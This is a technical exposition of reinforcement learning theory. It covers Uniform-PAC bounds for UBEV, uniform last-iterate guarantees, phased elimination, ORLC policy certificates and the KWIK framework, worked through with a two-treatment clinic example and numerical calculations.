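The proof first defines a failure event that includes six kinds of error. In four of them, an estimate is too far from the true value: the estimate of the rewards, of the average optimal value of the next state, of single transition probabilities, or of the whole distribution over next states. The other two occur when the agent has visited an entry much less often than expected under its policies. Each kind of error is allowed a small share of the failure probability δ, and the intervals cover all sample sizes, so the probability that any error ever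 occurs is at most δ. The rest of the proof assumes that none occurs.

The published constants are slightly too small. The width φ contains 18SAH/δ where the appendix needs 27SAH/δ, and a sum that should be at most δ is about 1.11δ. Changing the 18 to 31 would correct both without changing the order of the bound, though it would make the intervals about 2% wider in the five-state example.

The second step is optimism. If the intervals hold, the true MDP is among those they allow, and UBEV plans for the most rewarding of these. The optimistic value of its policy is therefore at least the optimal return ρ*, so the optimality gap in episode k is at most that value minus the policy's true return. This bound does not involve the optimal policy. The gap can be large only if UBEV greatly overestimates the return of the policy it is about to play, and playing that policy produces data that reduce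 the error.

Next, the proof writes this overestimate as a sum over all entries, meaning all combinations of step, state and action. Each term is the error that UBEV makes about that one step, weighted by the probability w that the policy reaches the entry. A policy uses one action per state and step, so it has only SH entries, and the error in each is at most about H. The entries with w below ε/(3H²S) therefore add at most ε/3 in total.

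For the other entries, the proof must show that the agent has enough data. An episode is called "nice" if, for every entry that the policy is likely enough to reach, the expected count from earlier episodes is large enough for the actual count n to be at least a quarter of it. Each episode that is not nice adds at least ε/(3H²S) to the expected count of some entry that is still short of data. There are SAH entries, and each needs only a logarithmic expected count, so at most about S²AH³/ε episodes can fail to be nice.

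A pigeonhole argument then limits the number of nice episodes with a gap above ε. An entry with n observations has an error of order √(SH²/n), so its square is of order SH²/n. Over m visits these squares add up to SH² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which grows only as ln m. Summing over SAH entries, with another factor of H for combining the H steps of an episode, gives a total of order S²AH⁴, up to logarithms. Each nice episode with a gap above ε contributes at least (2ε/3)² to this total, so there can be at most about S²AH⁴/ε² of them.

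UBEV's optimistic values come from the same data as its transition estimates, but an ordinary confidence interval for an average assumes that the values being averaged were fixed beforehand. The simple proof avoids this problem by bounding the error in the whole distribution over S next states, which adds an extra factor of S. The refined proof removes that factor by using the optimal values, which are unknown but fixed, so one interval for their average is enough. This leaves a remainder equal to the product of the error in the transition estimates and the error in the values. Both errors shrink with more data, so the remainder adds only on the order of 1/ε mistakes.

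The tolerance ε appears in the definitions of rare entries and nice episodes, but not in the algorithm or the failure event. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every ε. The pigeonhole step already introduces an ordinary logarithm, so the simpler √(ln n / n) intervals would have led to the same theorem up to logarithmic factors.

### The 2017 simulations

Dann and colleagues found that UBEV learned significantly faster than earlier optimistic algorithms on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, three actions and ten steps. About 85% of the rewards were zero, and the rest were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The algorithms were given the rewards and had to learn only the transitions. All of them used δ = 0.1, and those that needed a target accuracy used ε = 0.1.

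The comparison with a version of UCBVI is the most informative because the two algorithms differ essentially only in how their intervals shrink. This could plausibly affect performance at this scale. If ln T replaced 2 ln ln n in UBEV's formula, the interval for an entry with 100 observations in the five-state problem would be about 40% wider after 10 million episodes, and narrowing it to the original width would take about twice as much data.

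The results for several other competing algorithms come from altered versions. MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH wait for a set amount of data before they update their policy. With the delays that their proofs require, none of them would have updated even once in 10 million episodes, even with five states. Dann and colleagues therefore cut the delays by a factor of 1,000 for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning and 1,000,000 for UCFH, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantees. They also adapted the competing algorithms to step-dependent transitions without rederiving the constants, and chose the smaller constant when in doubt, which usually helped those algorithms.

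Each published curve shows the expected return, averaged over 1,000 episodes, from a single run on one random MDP. Other random seeds gave qualitatively similar results. One episode with a gap of 5 would lower such an average by 0.005, so the curves can show how fast an algorithm learns but would not reveal an isolated bad episode. Dann and colleagues did not plot the number of mistakes at different tolerances, which is what their theorem bounds.

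### Tabular rates in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since closed the remaining gap in regret for small, tabular problems. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the lower bound as √(H²SAT) with T counted in steps, which is √(SAH³K) for K episodes. UCBVI reaches this rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, or 24 billion for the largest of the simulated problems. Chi and colleagues describe an algorithm, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), that reaches it for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. MVP's bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies in the data, while UBEV's always allows for the full range of H − t.

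As Chi and colleagues state it, MVP's guarantee is not Uniform-PAC. The theorem fixes K in advance and bounds the regret only up to episode K, and the bound contains a logarithm of SAHK/δ. Even a regret bound that held for all K would not limit the number of mistakes. Chi and colleagues also derive a PAC bound of order SAH³/ε², the same order as the lower bound for mistakes, but it limits the number of episodes needed to find one good policy.

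A Uniform-PAC version of MVP may be possible. MVP recomputes its model only when the count of some entry reaches a power of two, so each entry's estimates change at most 23 times in 10 million episodes. Time-uniform intervals would have to hold only at sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and even a plain union bound over those sizes adds only a ln ln n term. But the regret proof also relies on a covering argument that uses the limited number of updates, and it is not obvious that this argument extends to an infinite run.

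Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, do bound the number of mistakes. Their algorithm is Bayesian: it starts from a prior belief about the MDP and updates it with each observation. For planning, it replaces the estimated reward with a mixture of that reward and a measure of its own uncertainty, and the uncertainty has more weight where the agent has less data. Their main setting has no episodes. Rewards count for less the further ahead they lie, by a discount factor γ per step, so that 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. They prove that the agent falls more than ε short of optimal in at most about

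SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²)

steps, up to logarithms. For small ε this matches the lower bound for their setting, and they believe it is the first such result for an agent that must learn by acting, without a simulator.

This bound, too, is for a single ε. The theorem fixes ε before setting η, the scaling factor for the uncertainty, so a different ε may require a different η. The regret theorem likewise holds for a fixed T. In the Bayesian version, Ma and Lee bound either regret or mistakes "depending on the choice of η", whereas one run of a Uniform-PAC algorithm satisfies both kinds of bound.

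They also prove that the method can fail. In a bandit with two actions, a confidently wrong prior leaves the agent with so little uncertainty that, with high probability, it keeps choosing the worse action and makes an unlimited number of mistakes. UBEV has no prior, and its width φ is always large for an action it has hardly tried.

New Uniform-PAC theorems still appear, such as the one in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, but that one covers problems with too many states to handle in a table. Among these tabular results, the algorithms with the newest and sharpest rates must be given K or ε in advance, whereas UBEV requires neither.

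## How late can a bad policy still be played?

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of mistakes regardless of when they occur, so it doesn't limit how late a mistake can come. Suppose a clinic always stays at least one mistake below its bound, and its program is then changed to give patient 1,000,000 treatment 2 and ignore the outcome. This adds at most one mistake at each tolerance, so the clinic still meets the same bound, and it would also do so if the change applied to patient one billion instead.

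### A bound that falls with time

The uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee of Liu and colleagues caps the gap in every episode t at a level F that depends on t:

P(Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F is polynomial in log(1/δ) and consists of powers of log t and 1/t. As printed, the definition also admits a constant F, which every algorithm satisfies if the constant is large enough. The guarantee is therefore only informative when F falls to zero.

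Suppose F = √(C/t). Then episode t can have a gap above ε only if ε < √(C/t), or t < C/ε². Fewer than C/ε² episodes meet this condition, for all ε at once, so the algorithm is Uniform-PAC with a ceiling of C/ε². For C = 100 and a gap of 0.2, the Uniform-PAC ceiling alone allows 2,500 patients to get treatment 2 at any point in the sequence, while ULI requires all of them to be among the first 2,500 patients. Adding up the bounds over T episodes also limits regret to 2√(CT), or 20,000 for a million patients, almost exactly the figure from the Uniform-PAC ceiling.

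F cannot fall faster than 1/√t on every bandit. If it did, the gaps would sum to a regret that grows more slowly than √T, which known lower bounds rule out. Liu and colleagues therefore call a ULI guarantee near-optimal if F falls as 1/√t up to logarithmic factors.

Uniform-PAC does not imply ULI. The clinic with the extra instruction doesn't quite prove this, because √(C/t) still covers a gap of 0.2 at patient 1,000,000 if C is 40,000. A better counterexample is a clinic that tests both treatments equally until it knows the gap to within a factor of two, and then gives the better one to everyone except a single later patient. That patient is number e^(1/g), where g is the estimated gap. If the estimate is exact, this is patient 22,026 for a gap of 0.1 and roughly patient 485 million for a gap of 0.05. The clinic is still Uniform-PAC, because it makes only one extra mistake. But when t is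 that patient's number, the gap is about 1/ln t. Any F that shrinks as a positive power of 1/t eventually falls below this, so no single F of that kind can cover all such clinics.

### Why optimism leads to late mistakes

Nobody would design a clinic like that, but ordinary optimistic algorithms also make very late mistakes. Those with a log T in their intervals return to the worse treatment for ever, so no falling F can hold for them. Liu and colleagues also study lil'UCB, an optimistic bandit algorithm that avoids this problem. In their version, it adds a bonus of

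√((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n)

to the average of an action with n observations. This has the same form as UBEV's interval.

Removing chance from the rewards isolates the effect of the bonus. In the clinic, treatment 1 now always yields exactly 0.7 and treatment 2 exactly 0.5, so the clinic chooses treatment 2 whenever its bonus exceeds treatment 1's by at least 0.2. Each patient on treatment 2 slightly lowers that treatment's bonus, and the clinic then gives patients treatment 1 until its bonus has fallen enough to restore the difference. Eventually treatment 2's bonus is barely above 0.2, so treatment 1's bonus has to fall almost to zero before treatment 2 is chosen again, which takes an enormous number of patients.

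With δ = 0.05, the clinic gives treatment 2 to only 161 patients in total. The last three are roughly patient numbers 3.8 million, 12 million and 226 million. A bound of √(C/t) would cover the last one only if C were at least about 9 million.

Liu and colleagues prove that with a gap of Δ, the last mistake comes at a time t of at least order 1/Δ⁴. The gap at that time is therefore at least of order t^(−1/4), much larger than the near-optimal t^(−1/2). One step of their proof can be tightened to give a later time. Near the end, one more observation lowers the bonus by only about Δ³/(2L), where L is the numerator under the root. Treatment 1's bonus must fall below this amount before the last mistake can happen, so t is of order 1/Δ⁶ and the gap is of order t^(−1/6). Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB has any ULI guarantee with a slower rate. They note that their lower bound applies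 to all optimistic algorithms with a bonus of similar form.

### Elimination in phases

Elimination algorithms avoid late mistakes by discarding an action permanently once the data show that another is better. In the phased version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the clinic works as follows:

1. In phase ℓ, it gives every surviving treatment to 2^(2ℓ+1) ln(4Kℓ²/δ) patients, rounded up, where K is the number of treatments at the start.
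2. It computes each treatment's average from this phase's patients only, with an interval of 2^(−ℓ−1) to either side.
3. It drops every treatment whose upper end lies below another treatment's lower end, and starts the next phase with the rest.

For two treatments and δ = 0.05, the phases are:

| Phase | Patients per treatment | Interval to either side | Patients so far, if both survive | The clinic must drop any gap above |
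|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.25 | 82 | 1 |
| 2 | 207 | 0.125 | 496 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 931 | 0.0625 | 2,358 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4,019 | 0.03125 | 10,396 | 0.125 |

The figures in the last column hold if every confidence interval contains the true value, which happens with probability at least 95% across all phases. The true gap can then exceed the observed difference by at most two half-widths. Since the clinic drops a treatment when the observed difference is more than two half-widths, it drops any treatment with a true gap of more than four half-widths by the end of the phase.

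If the treatments have success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the clinic must drop treatment 2 by patient 10,396. It nearly always drops it by patient 2,358, because after phase 3 an observed difference above 0.125 is enough to rule the treatment out. In about one run in seven, it drops the treatment earlier, after phase 2.

The 1/√t rate arises because each phase is a little over four times as long as the one before and halves the largest gap that can survive. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of order √(K ln(K ln t/δ)/t). They obtain the same order when the clinic eliminates treatments between phases and uses Exp3.P, an algorithm for rewards that an adversary may choose, to pick treatments within each phase.

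F depends only on K, δ and t, so an operator can calculate it before the first patient arrives, but it can't reflect what the clinic has learned. With the published constants, F is still about 0.14 at patient 100,000, although the clinic has almost certainly used only the better treatment for more than 97,000 patients.

Elimination also puts more patients on the worse treatment. The phased clinic typically gives treatment 2 to 1,179 patients, against 161 under lil'UCB, partly because it discards data from earlier phases. But even if the clinic kept all its data, used lil'UCB's intervals and checked after every pair of patients, it would need 666 patients on treatment 2. Elimination requires two intervals of equal width to separate, so each must be half as wide as the gap, which takes about four times as much data. Under optimism, treatment 1's interval keeps shrinking while treatment 2 is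 not being given.

Liu and colleagues expect optimistic algorithms to start with lower regret and later fall behind, and they suggest looking for the turning point. In this clinic, the turning point doesn't matter in practice. Under the √(ln T/n) intervals from the previous section, optimism would fall behind phased elimination only after about 3 × 10²⁰ patients. Under lil'UCB it never would, since that clinic stops at 161. So elimination is the better choice here only for someone who cares when the mistakes happen and will accept several times as many of them.

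### From treatments to policies

Liu and colleagues extend elimination to tabular episodic MDPs by treating every deterministic policy as an action. There are A^(SH) such policies, so testing each one separately would take far too many episodes. The algorithm instead learns the transition probabilities and combines them with the rewards, which are known from the start, to estimate the returns of all surviving policies together.

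During a phase, the algorithm does not use the real rewards. It plays the surviving policy with the highest estimated total uncertainty, which leads it to the states and actions it has visited least. At the end of the phase, it estimates each survivor's return under the real rewards and eliminates those that are clearly worse than the best. The falling bound applies during exploration too, because the algorithm explores only with policies that have survived so far.

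Their theorem bounds the gap in episode t by the order of

√(S³AH⁵/t) × log(tSAH/δ).

The bound on the gap is near-optimal in t but not in S and H. The regret bound that follows from it is SH times the lowest possible rate, or 50 times for the problem with five states, three actions and ten steps. For that problem, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the gap falls to 1 out of a possible 10 only after 37.5 million episodes. This figure may be too low, because the published proof appears to drop a factor of H when it combines its last inequalities. Restoring it would change H⁵ to H⁷ and raise the figure to 3.75 billion.

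Computation is a worse problem. With five states, three actions and ten steps there are 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³, and in each episode the algorithm must re-evaluate every policy it has not yet eliminated. UBEV plans for the same problem with roughly 750 multiplications, because it plans backward without listing whole policies. Liu and colleagues say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient and suggest that eliminating single actions instead of policies might help. They also conjecture that no algorithm can combine a ULI guarantee with a bound that depends only logarithmically on H.

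Progress has been faster on a related problem, the constrained MDP, in which the agent must collect reward while keeping some cost within a limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reduces the number of episodes needed for the latest policy to be accurate to within ε from the order of ε^(−14) to ε^(−6) in the tabular case. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number falls from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶. The constrained problem still needs far more episodes than the order of ε^(−2) that a bound of √(C/t) corresponds to. The paper also gives a computationally efficient algorithm for problems with linear structure.

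### When the eliminated treatment was the better one

An elimination algorithm cannot undo a wrong elimination. If an unlucky phase makes the clinic drop treatment 1, every later patient gets treatment 2. Both ULI and Uniform-PAC allow this in up to a share δ of runs. Sukenik and Merlis (2026) object to both guarantees for this reason in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, and propose bounding the expected number of ε-mistakes, which averages over all runs. A run that never stops making mistakes has an infinite count, so the average can be finite only if such runs have probability zero. If the average is finite for every ε, the gaps converge to zero with probability 1. If it is at most C/ε² for every ε, the expected regret is at most 2√(CT).

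Sukenik and Merlis prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve this on every bandit with success-or-failure rewards. Randomised algorithms can, if the gap is defined as the policy's average gap over its random choice. Suppose the clinic gives each patient treatment 2 with probability 1%. The policy's gap is 0.002, so it makes no mistakes at ε = 0.01, even though one patient in a hundred still gets the worse treatment. These patients keep providing data, so the clinic can discover if it has been favouring the wrong treatment.

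This also narrows the conflict between PAC bounds and expected regret that Dann and colleagues proved. Their proof assumes deterministic policies, for which limiting mistakes also limits how often the agent tries the worse action. Sukenik and Merlis show that Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, has a finite expected number of mistakes at every ε. For a known ε, they get a better bound from an algorithm that first eliminates actions, then mostly plays the one with the best average and occasionally tries the others at random.

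Less drastic forms of elimination also give bounds that fall with time. For contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) describes "soft-elimination" methods whose gap falls roughly as √(d/t), where d measures the size of the problem. The paper also explains why the argument does not easily extend to two-player games.

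A finite expected number of mistakes does not limit how late they can happen, however, and with random trials the treatment of a late patient is again uncertain. If the clinic tries treatment 2 on patient t with probability 1/t, the policy's gap falls to zero, but over an infinite run the clinic still gives treatment 2 to infinitely many patients. In at least 95% of runs under phased elimination, no patient after number 10,396 gets treatment 2.

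## How does an algorithm compute a certificate before an episode?

A clinic using an optimistic algorithm may still give treatment 2 to a patient after treating millions of others. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues allow such late mistakes but require the algorithm to warn of them. Before each episode, it must output how much reward its next policy can be expected to earn and how far that policy may fall short of the best one. An optimistic algorithm already keeps almost all the data needed to compute both figures.

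### What the algorithm announces

Before episode k, the algorithm outputs its policy π_k and two certificates. The return certificate I_k is an interval that should contain the policy's return ρ(π_k). The optimality certificate ε_k is a number that the optimality gap Δ_k should not exceed. A clinic about to use treatment 1 might announce a return between 0.48 and 0.92 and a gap of at most 0.44. The return here is the chance of recovery. The patient's own outcome is either 0 or 1, so it always lies outside this interval.

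The definition also requires ε_k to be at least as large as the length of I_k. The algorithm can meet this requirement without increasing ε_k by using its upper bound on the best return as the top of I_k, because no policy's return can exceed that bound.

An algorithm satisfies an IPOC bound F (for "individual policy certificates") if two conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. One is validity: in every episode k, ρ(π_k) lies in I_k and Δ_k ≤ ε_k. The other is that the certificates shrink, in one of two senses:

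- cumulative version: ε_1 + … + ε_T ≤ F(T) for every T;
- mistake version: for every ε > 0, at most F(ε) episodes have ε_k > ε.

Here F may also depend on δ and on properties of the environment such as S, A and H. The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.1, a run has at least a 90% chance of containing no wrong certificate, however long it lasts.

Certificates must shrink as well as be valid. Otherwise, an algorithm could output the interval from 0 to H and a gap of at most H before every episode, which would always be correct but useless. Since ε_k is at least Δ_k, the certificates can keep shrinking only if the policies improve.

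Steier aptly describes the benefit as a change from a retrospective guarantee about the final policy to a prospective one about the current policy. But Steier's formal definition leaves out the shrinking condition, so the constant H would count as a certificate. The definition also applies the failure probability to each episode separately, which would allow an average of 100,000 wrong certificates over a million episodes with δ = 0.1.

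### From counts to a certificate

Dann and colleagues built ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") for tabular problems. For each state s and action a, it keeps the number of observations n, the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. ORLC is designed for problems where rewards and transitions don't depend on the step, so it pools data from all steps, whereas UBEV keeps separate statistics for each step. For simplicity, every episode is assumed to start in the same state.

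Before an episode, ORLC plans backwards from step H to step 1, as UBEV does, but it computes two values for each action:

U = min{H − h + 1, r̂ + P̂U′ + ψ}

L = max{0, r̂ + P̂L′ − ψ}

Here h is the current step, ψ is the width of the confidence interval, and P̂U′ and P̂L′ are the averages of the next states' upper and lower values. In each state, ORLC chooses the action with the highest U and stores that action's U and L. It stores this L even if another action has a higher one, because the lower value has to describe the policy that ORLC is about to play.

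At step 1 the calculation is complete. ORLC announces the interval from L to U as the return certificate and its length, U − L, as ε_k. Then it plays the episode and updates its counts. As long as the confidence intervals hold,

L ≤ ρ(π_k) ≤ ρ* ≤ U,

so both the policy's return and the best possible return lie in the interval, and the gap between them cannot exceed its length. In a plain-language account of the work, Stanford AI Lab points out that optimistic algorithms provide the upper end "for free". Only the lower one is new. For the problem with five states, three actions and ten steps, the extra work raises the number of multiplications from about 750 to perhaps three times that.

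A two-step treatment shows how uncertainty travels backwards. Suppose the first step has an average reward of 0.5 and a width of 0.15. It has led to a common state 80% of the time and to a rare state 20% of the time. The common state's value lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rare state's between 0.1 and 0.9. Then

U = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.39

L = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.77

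and ε_k is 0.62. The first step's own width contributes 0.30 of this, counted once at each end, and each of the two states contributes 0.16. The rare state matters as much as the common one because the agent knows so little about it.

### Certificates in the clinic

All of ORLC's widths depend on

φ = √((0.52/n) × (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ))),

capped at 1, with ln ln n replaced by 0 for very small n. This is a time-uniform interval of the same kind as UBEV's, with smaller constants. The main version of ORLC uses the simplified width

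ψ = (1 + √12 σ)φ + 45SH²φ² + (1/H) × P̂(U′ − L′),

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's upper value under the observed frequencies. The appendix gives a refined version that computes several valid widths for each end of the interval and uses the smallest. Both versions have the same theoretical guarantee.

The clinic example has no next state, so the refined width is φ and the simplified width is φ + 45φ². Dann and colleagues don't work through this case, so the following figures were calculated independently from their formulas. They assume two treatments and δ = 0.1, when 70% of the patients on treatment 1 have recovered and the clinic is about to use it again.

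| Patients on treatment 1 so far | Return certificate, refined | ε_k, refined | ε_k, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.92 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.677 to 0.723 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.698 to 0.702 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 |

After 100 patients the simplified certificate is trivial, and after 10,000 it is twice as large as the refined one. The term 45φ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it hardly matters after a million patients.

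The choice of version matters far more in larger problems. With five states, three actions, ten steps and δ = 0.1, the simplified certificate stays at 0 to 10 until the agent has tried some of the relevant actions about 170,000 times each. A similar calculation shows that the refined certificate is at most about 4.6 after 10,000 observations of each state-action pair, and about 1.1 after 100,000. Collecting 100,000 observations of each pair would take at least 150,000 episodes.

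The certificate doesn't fall steadily, because it describes the policy about to be played. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have recovered on treatment 1 and 13 of 26 on treatment 2. With the refined widths, the upper ends are 0.922 and 0.924, so the clinic gives the next patient treatment 2. For that patient, ε_k is 0.85 instead of the 0.44 it would have been with treatment 1, and the lower end of the return certificate is 0.08 instead of 0.48.

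The same happens with a very late mistake. After a million patients on treatment 1, the usual certificate is about 0.005. If the observed rates are still 0.7 and 0.5, the clinic can choose treatment 2 only while that treatment's upper end is above 0.7, so its width must be more than 0.2 and ε_k more than 0.4. The patient who gets the worse treatment therefore gets a certificate about 80 times as large as usual.

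Phased elimination's falling bound was still about 0.14 at patient 100,000. ORLC's refined certificate after 100,000 patients on treatment 1 is about 0.015, because it uses the clinic's own records. However, an operator knows the phased elimination bound in advance and learns ORLC's certificate only one patient ahead.

### Why the lower end is harder

The upper end requires only an estimate of the optimal values. These were fixed before the first episode, so an ordinary confidence interval is enough.

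The lower end concerns the policy ORLC is about to play, and ORLC chose that policy using the same data, so an ordinary interval can be badly wrong. Suppose a clinic tests a thousand treatments on 100 patients each, and every treatment succeeds half the time. The best record will typically be about 66 recoveries. A 95% interval for a single treatment extends 0.14 to either side and doesn't account for choosing the treatment by its record, so it runs from 0.52 to 0.80 and misses the true rate of 0.5.

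Somewhat wider intervals would solve the problem if there were only a thousand policies, but an MDP with five states, three actions and ten steps has about 7 × 10²³. Model-based evaluation usually handles this by bounding the error in the whole distribution over next states, as UBEV's simple proof does. This bound holds for every policy at once, but its width is of order H√S × φ, so reaching a given width takes S times as much data as it would without the factor of √S.

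ORLC avoids most of this penalty by writing the value of the current policy as the optimal value minus the policy's shortfall from it. The optimal value is fixed, so the ordinary interval applies. The shortfall depends on the data, but it can't be larger than U′ − L′, the length of the interval at the next step. ORLC has already computed that length because it plans backwards.

The error in the estimated transitions also affects the shortfall, but it multiplies a quantity that is shrinking too. The total width is therefore roughly of order Hφ + SH²φ². The number of states, S, appears only in the φ² term, which falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. UBEV's refined proof also separated fixed optimal values from a small remainder. ORLC makes this separation within the algorithm and uses it to compute a number that the user can see.

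This explains the last term of ψ, which adds 1/H of the width of the next step's interval to the current one. The widening compounds at a rate of order 1/H per step over H steps. Dann and colleagues show that this multiplies their bound by at most e⁶, or about 400, however long the episode is. With a factor that large, the theorem's constants are as unsuitable for forecasts as UBEV's. The announced certificates don't contain this factor, because ORLC computes them directly from its data.

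We can prove that the upper and lower values are correct by working backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step all values are zero, so both are correct there. If they are correct at one step and no confidence interval has failed, the widths are large enough to make them correct at the step before, and so on back to step 1. The argument covers every episode because the intervals hold at all sample sizes.

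### How the lower end improves exploration

The lower values also help ORLC to explore. ORLC's exploration bonus, like MVP's, depends on how much the value of the next state varies. Ideally, the bonus would use the standard deviation of the next state's optimal value.

That standard deviation is unknown. An algorithm can replace the optimal values with its optimistic ones, but then it has to allow for the difference between the two, which it can't observe either. UCBVI uses an allowance derived through a long regret analysis with extra probabilistic bounds. ORLC uses U′ − L′ instead. The optimal value lies between L′ and U′, so the optimistic value exceeds it by at most U′ − L′.

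When the data already give precise estimates of the next states' values, U′ − L′ is small and ORLC needs little extra bonus. Stanford AI Lab describes ORLC as less conservative and quicker to adjust to the data. ORLC's regret bound lacks a term of order √(H³T) that appears in UCBVI's, which matters when H is larger than SA. With two states, two actions and 100 steps, that term is five times the lowest possible rate, so ORLC's bound is much better at large T. With five states, three actions and ten steps, the term is smaller than the leading one, and removing it makes little difference.

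### How many certificates can be large?

In the clinic, the refined certificate for a treatment is at most 2φ, which falls to 0.2 after 516 uses. So at most 2 × 516 = 1,032 patients can receive a certificate above 0.2, whatever the two success rates are. If the rates are 0.7 and 0.5 and the recorded rates match them, the number is about 640, because the clinic stops using treatment 2 after giving it to roughly 120 patients.

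For tabular MDPs, Dann and colleagues prove a mistake IPOC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certificates are valid and, for every ε, the number of episodes with ε_k > ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

up to logarithms. Their proof gives a slightly better final term, with H³ replaced by H² × min(A, H). It has the same structure as UBEV's proof, with certificates in place of gaps.

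The leading term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so the result is minimax, or the best possible in the worst case, up to those factors. This holds when ε is at most on the order of 1/(SH), because the leading term is then the larger one. With ten steps and a maximum possible return of 10, that threshold is 0.02 for five states and 0.0005 for 200 states. For 200 states, UBEV's better rate applied only when ε was 0.000008 or smaller. Dann and colleagues report that ORLC was the first algorithm to reach the minimax rate for PAC and Uniform-PAC.

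The leading term of ORLC's bound contains H², while UBEV's contains H⁴. One of the two factors of H comes from a better method, and the other comes from ORLC's assumption that the transitions are the same at every step. Under this assumption, ORLC has SA quantities to learn, while UBEV has SAH, and a single episode can supply up to H observations of one of them. ORLC can also handle transitions that depend on the step by treating each combination of state and step as a separate state. This replaces S with SH and gives SAH³/ε², which equals the lower bound for step-dependent transitions and is a factor of H below UBEV's bound.

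That remaining factor of H comes from using the standard deviation. UBEV's proof allows an error of order H at each of H steps, and the squares of these errors can add up to H³. But the variances of the next-state values along an episode add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which can't exceed H² because the total lies between 0 and H.

The comparison in "Policy Certificates: Towards Accountable Reinforcement Learning" understates ORLC's advantage over UBEV at moderate ε. It lists UBEV's lower-order term as S²AH³/ε, but the UBEV paper proves only S³A²H⁴/ε, which is larger by a factor of SAH, or 150 for the five-state problem.

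### What the mistake version implies

A mistake IPOC bound implies a Uniform-PAC bound with the same F and δ. Suppose all certificates are valid, so ε_k ≥ Δ_k in every episode k. Then any episode whose gap Δ_k exceeds ε also has a certificate above ε. At most F(ε) episodes have certificates above ε, so at most F(ε) have gaps above ε. This holds for every ε at once.

Applying the area argument for Uniform-PAC to the certificates instead of the gaps bounds the sum of the first T certificates, which gives a cumulative IPOC bound. Each gap is at most its certificate, so the same bound limits regret. For ORLC, the bound is of order √(SAH²T) + S²AH³, up to logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound and becomes the larger one after about S³AH⁴ episodes, which is 3.75 million for the five-state problem and 240 billion for 200 states.

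The bound also guarantees that the user will eventually be able to identify a good policy. At most F(ε) certificates can exceed ε, so at least one of the first F(ε) + 1 must be ε or less, and the policy that came with it is within ε of the best. After 1,033 patients, for example, the clinic must have announced at least one certificate of 0.2 or less. A Uniform-PAC algorithm with the same F will also have played such a policy by then, but the user can't tell in which episode. With certificates, the user can stop at any time and keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far, without choosing ε in advance. This only works if the episodes are alike, since a policy that was good for one patient may be wrong for another with a different background.

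The cumulative version also provides a good policy, because the smallest certificate can't be larger than the average. Suppose the certificates add up to at most 20√T over T episodes. After a million episodes their average is at most 0.02, so at least one policy has a certified gap of 0.02 or less. With only an expected regret bound of the same size, the best available method was to pick a past policy at random, and the chance that its gap was 0.1 or more could be as high as one in five.

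But the cumulative version implies neither PAC nor Uniform-PAC, because certificates above a threshold can keep appearing forever as long as they become rare enough. The clinic's bad choices can do the same under a logarithmic regret bound. The same paper's second algorithm, ORLC-SI, is for episodes with context and has only a cumulative bound.

Steier writes that the sum of the certificates "tracks regret up to lower-order terms". The theorem shows only that the sum and the regret have worst-case bounds of the same order, and on a particular problem the two can differ greatly. If the clinic gives treatment 2 to about 120 of the first million patients, its regret is about 24. The refined certificates for the same patients add up to about 9,500. Nearly all of that total comes from patients on treatment 1, whose gap is zero but whose certificates shrink slowly toward zero. A certificate is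 a bound on how large the gap could still be, given the data, rather than an estimate of its actual size.

### Learning when to answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, had already proposed the KWIK framework for learners that detect when they lack the data to make a prediction. The learner is given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In each round it receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen, and either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know". If any prediction is off by more than ε, the whole run fails. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), and the learner observes an outcome only when it outputs "I don't know".

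For a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the bound on the number of "I don't know" answers is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner answers "I don't know" 150 times and records those tosses. It then stops collecting data and predicts the same figure every time, so its estimate never improves.

Their route-finding example shows how this self-knowledge helps exploration. An agent must find the cheapest of three routes, and the cost of each road is a fixed but unknown combination of three known features. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, a standard regression can fit the data perfectly and predict a cost of 14 for both other routes. The agent then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A KWIK learner detects that its data do not determine the cost of one of the roads on the top route. It temporarily assumes that this road costs nothing,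 tries it, and finds the cheapest route on the second trip.

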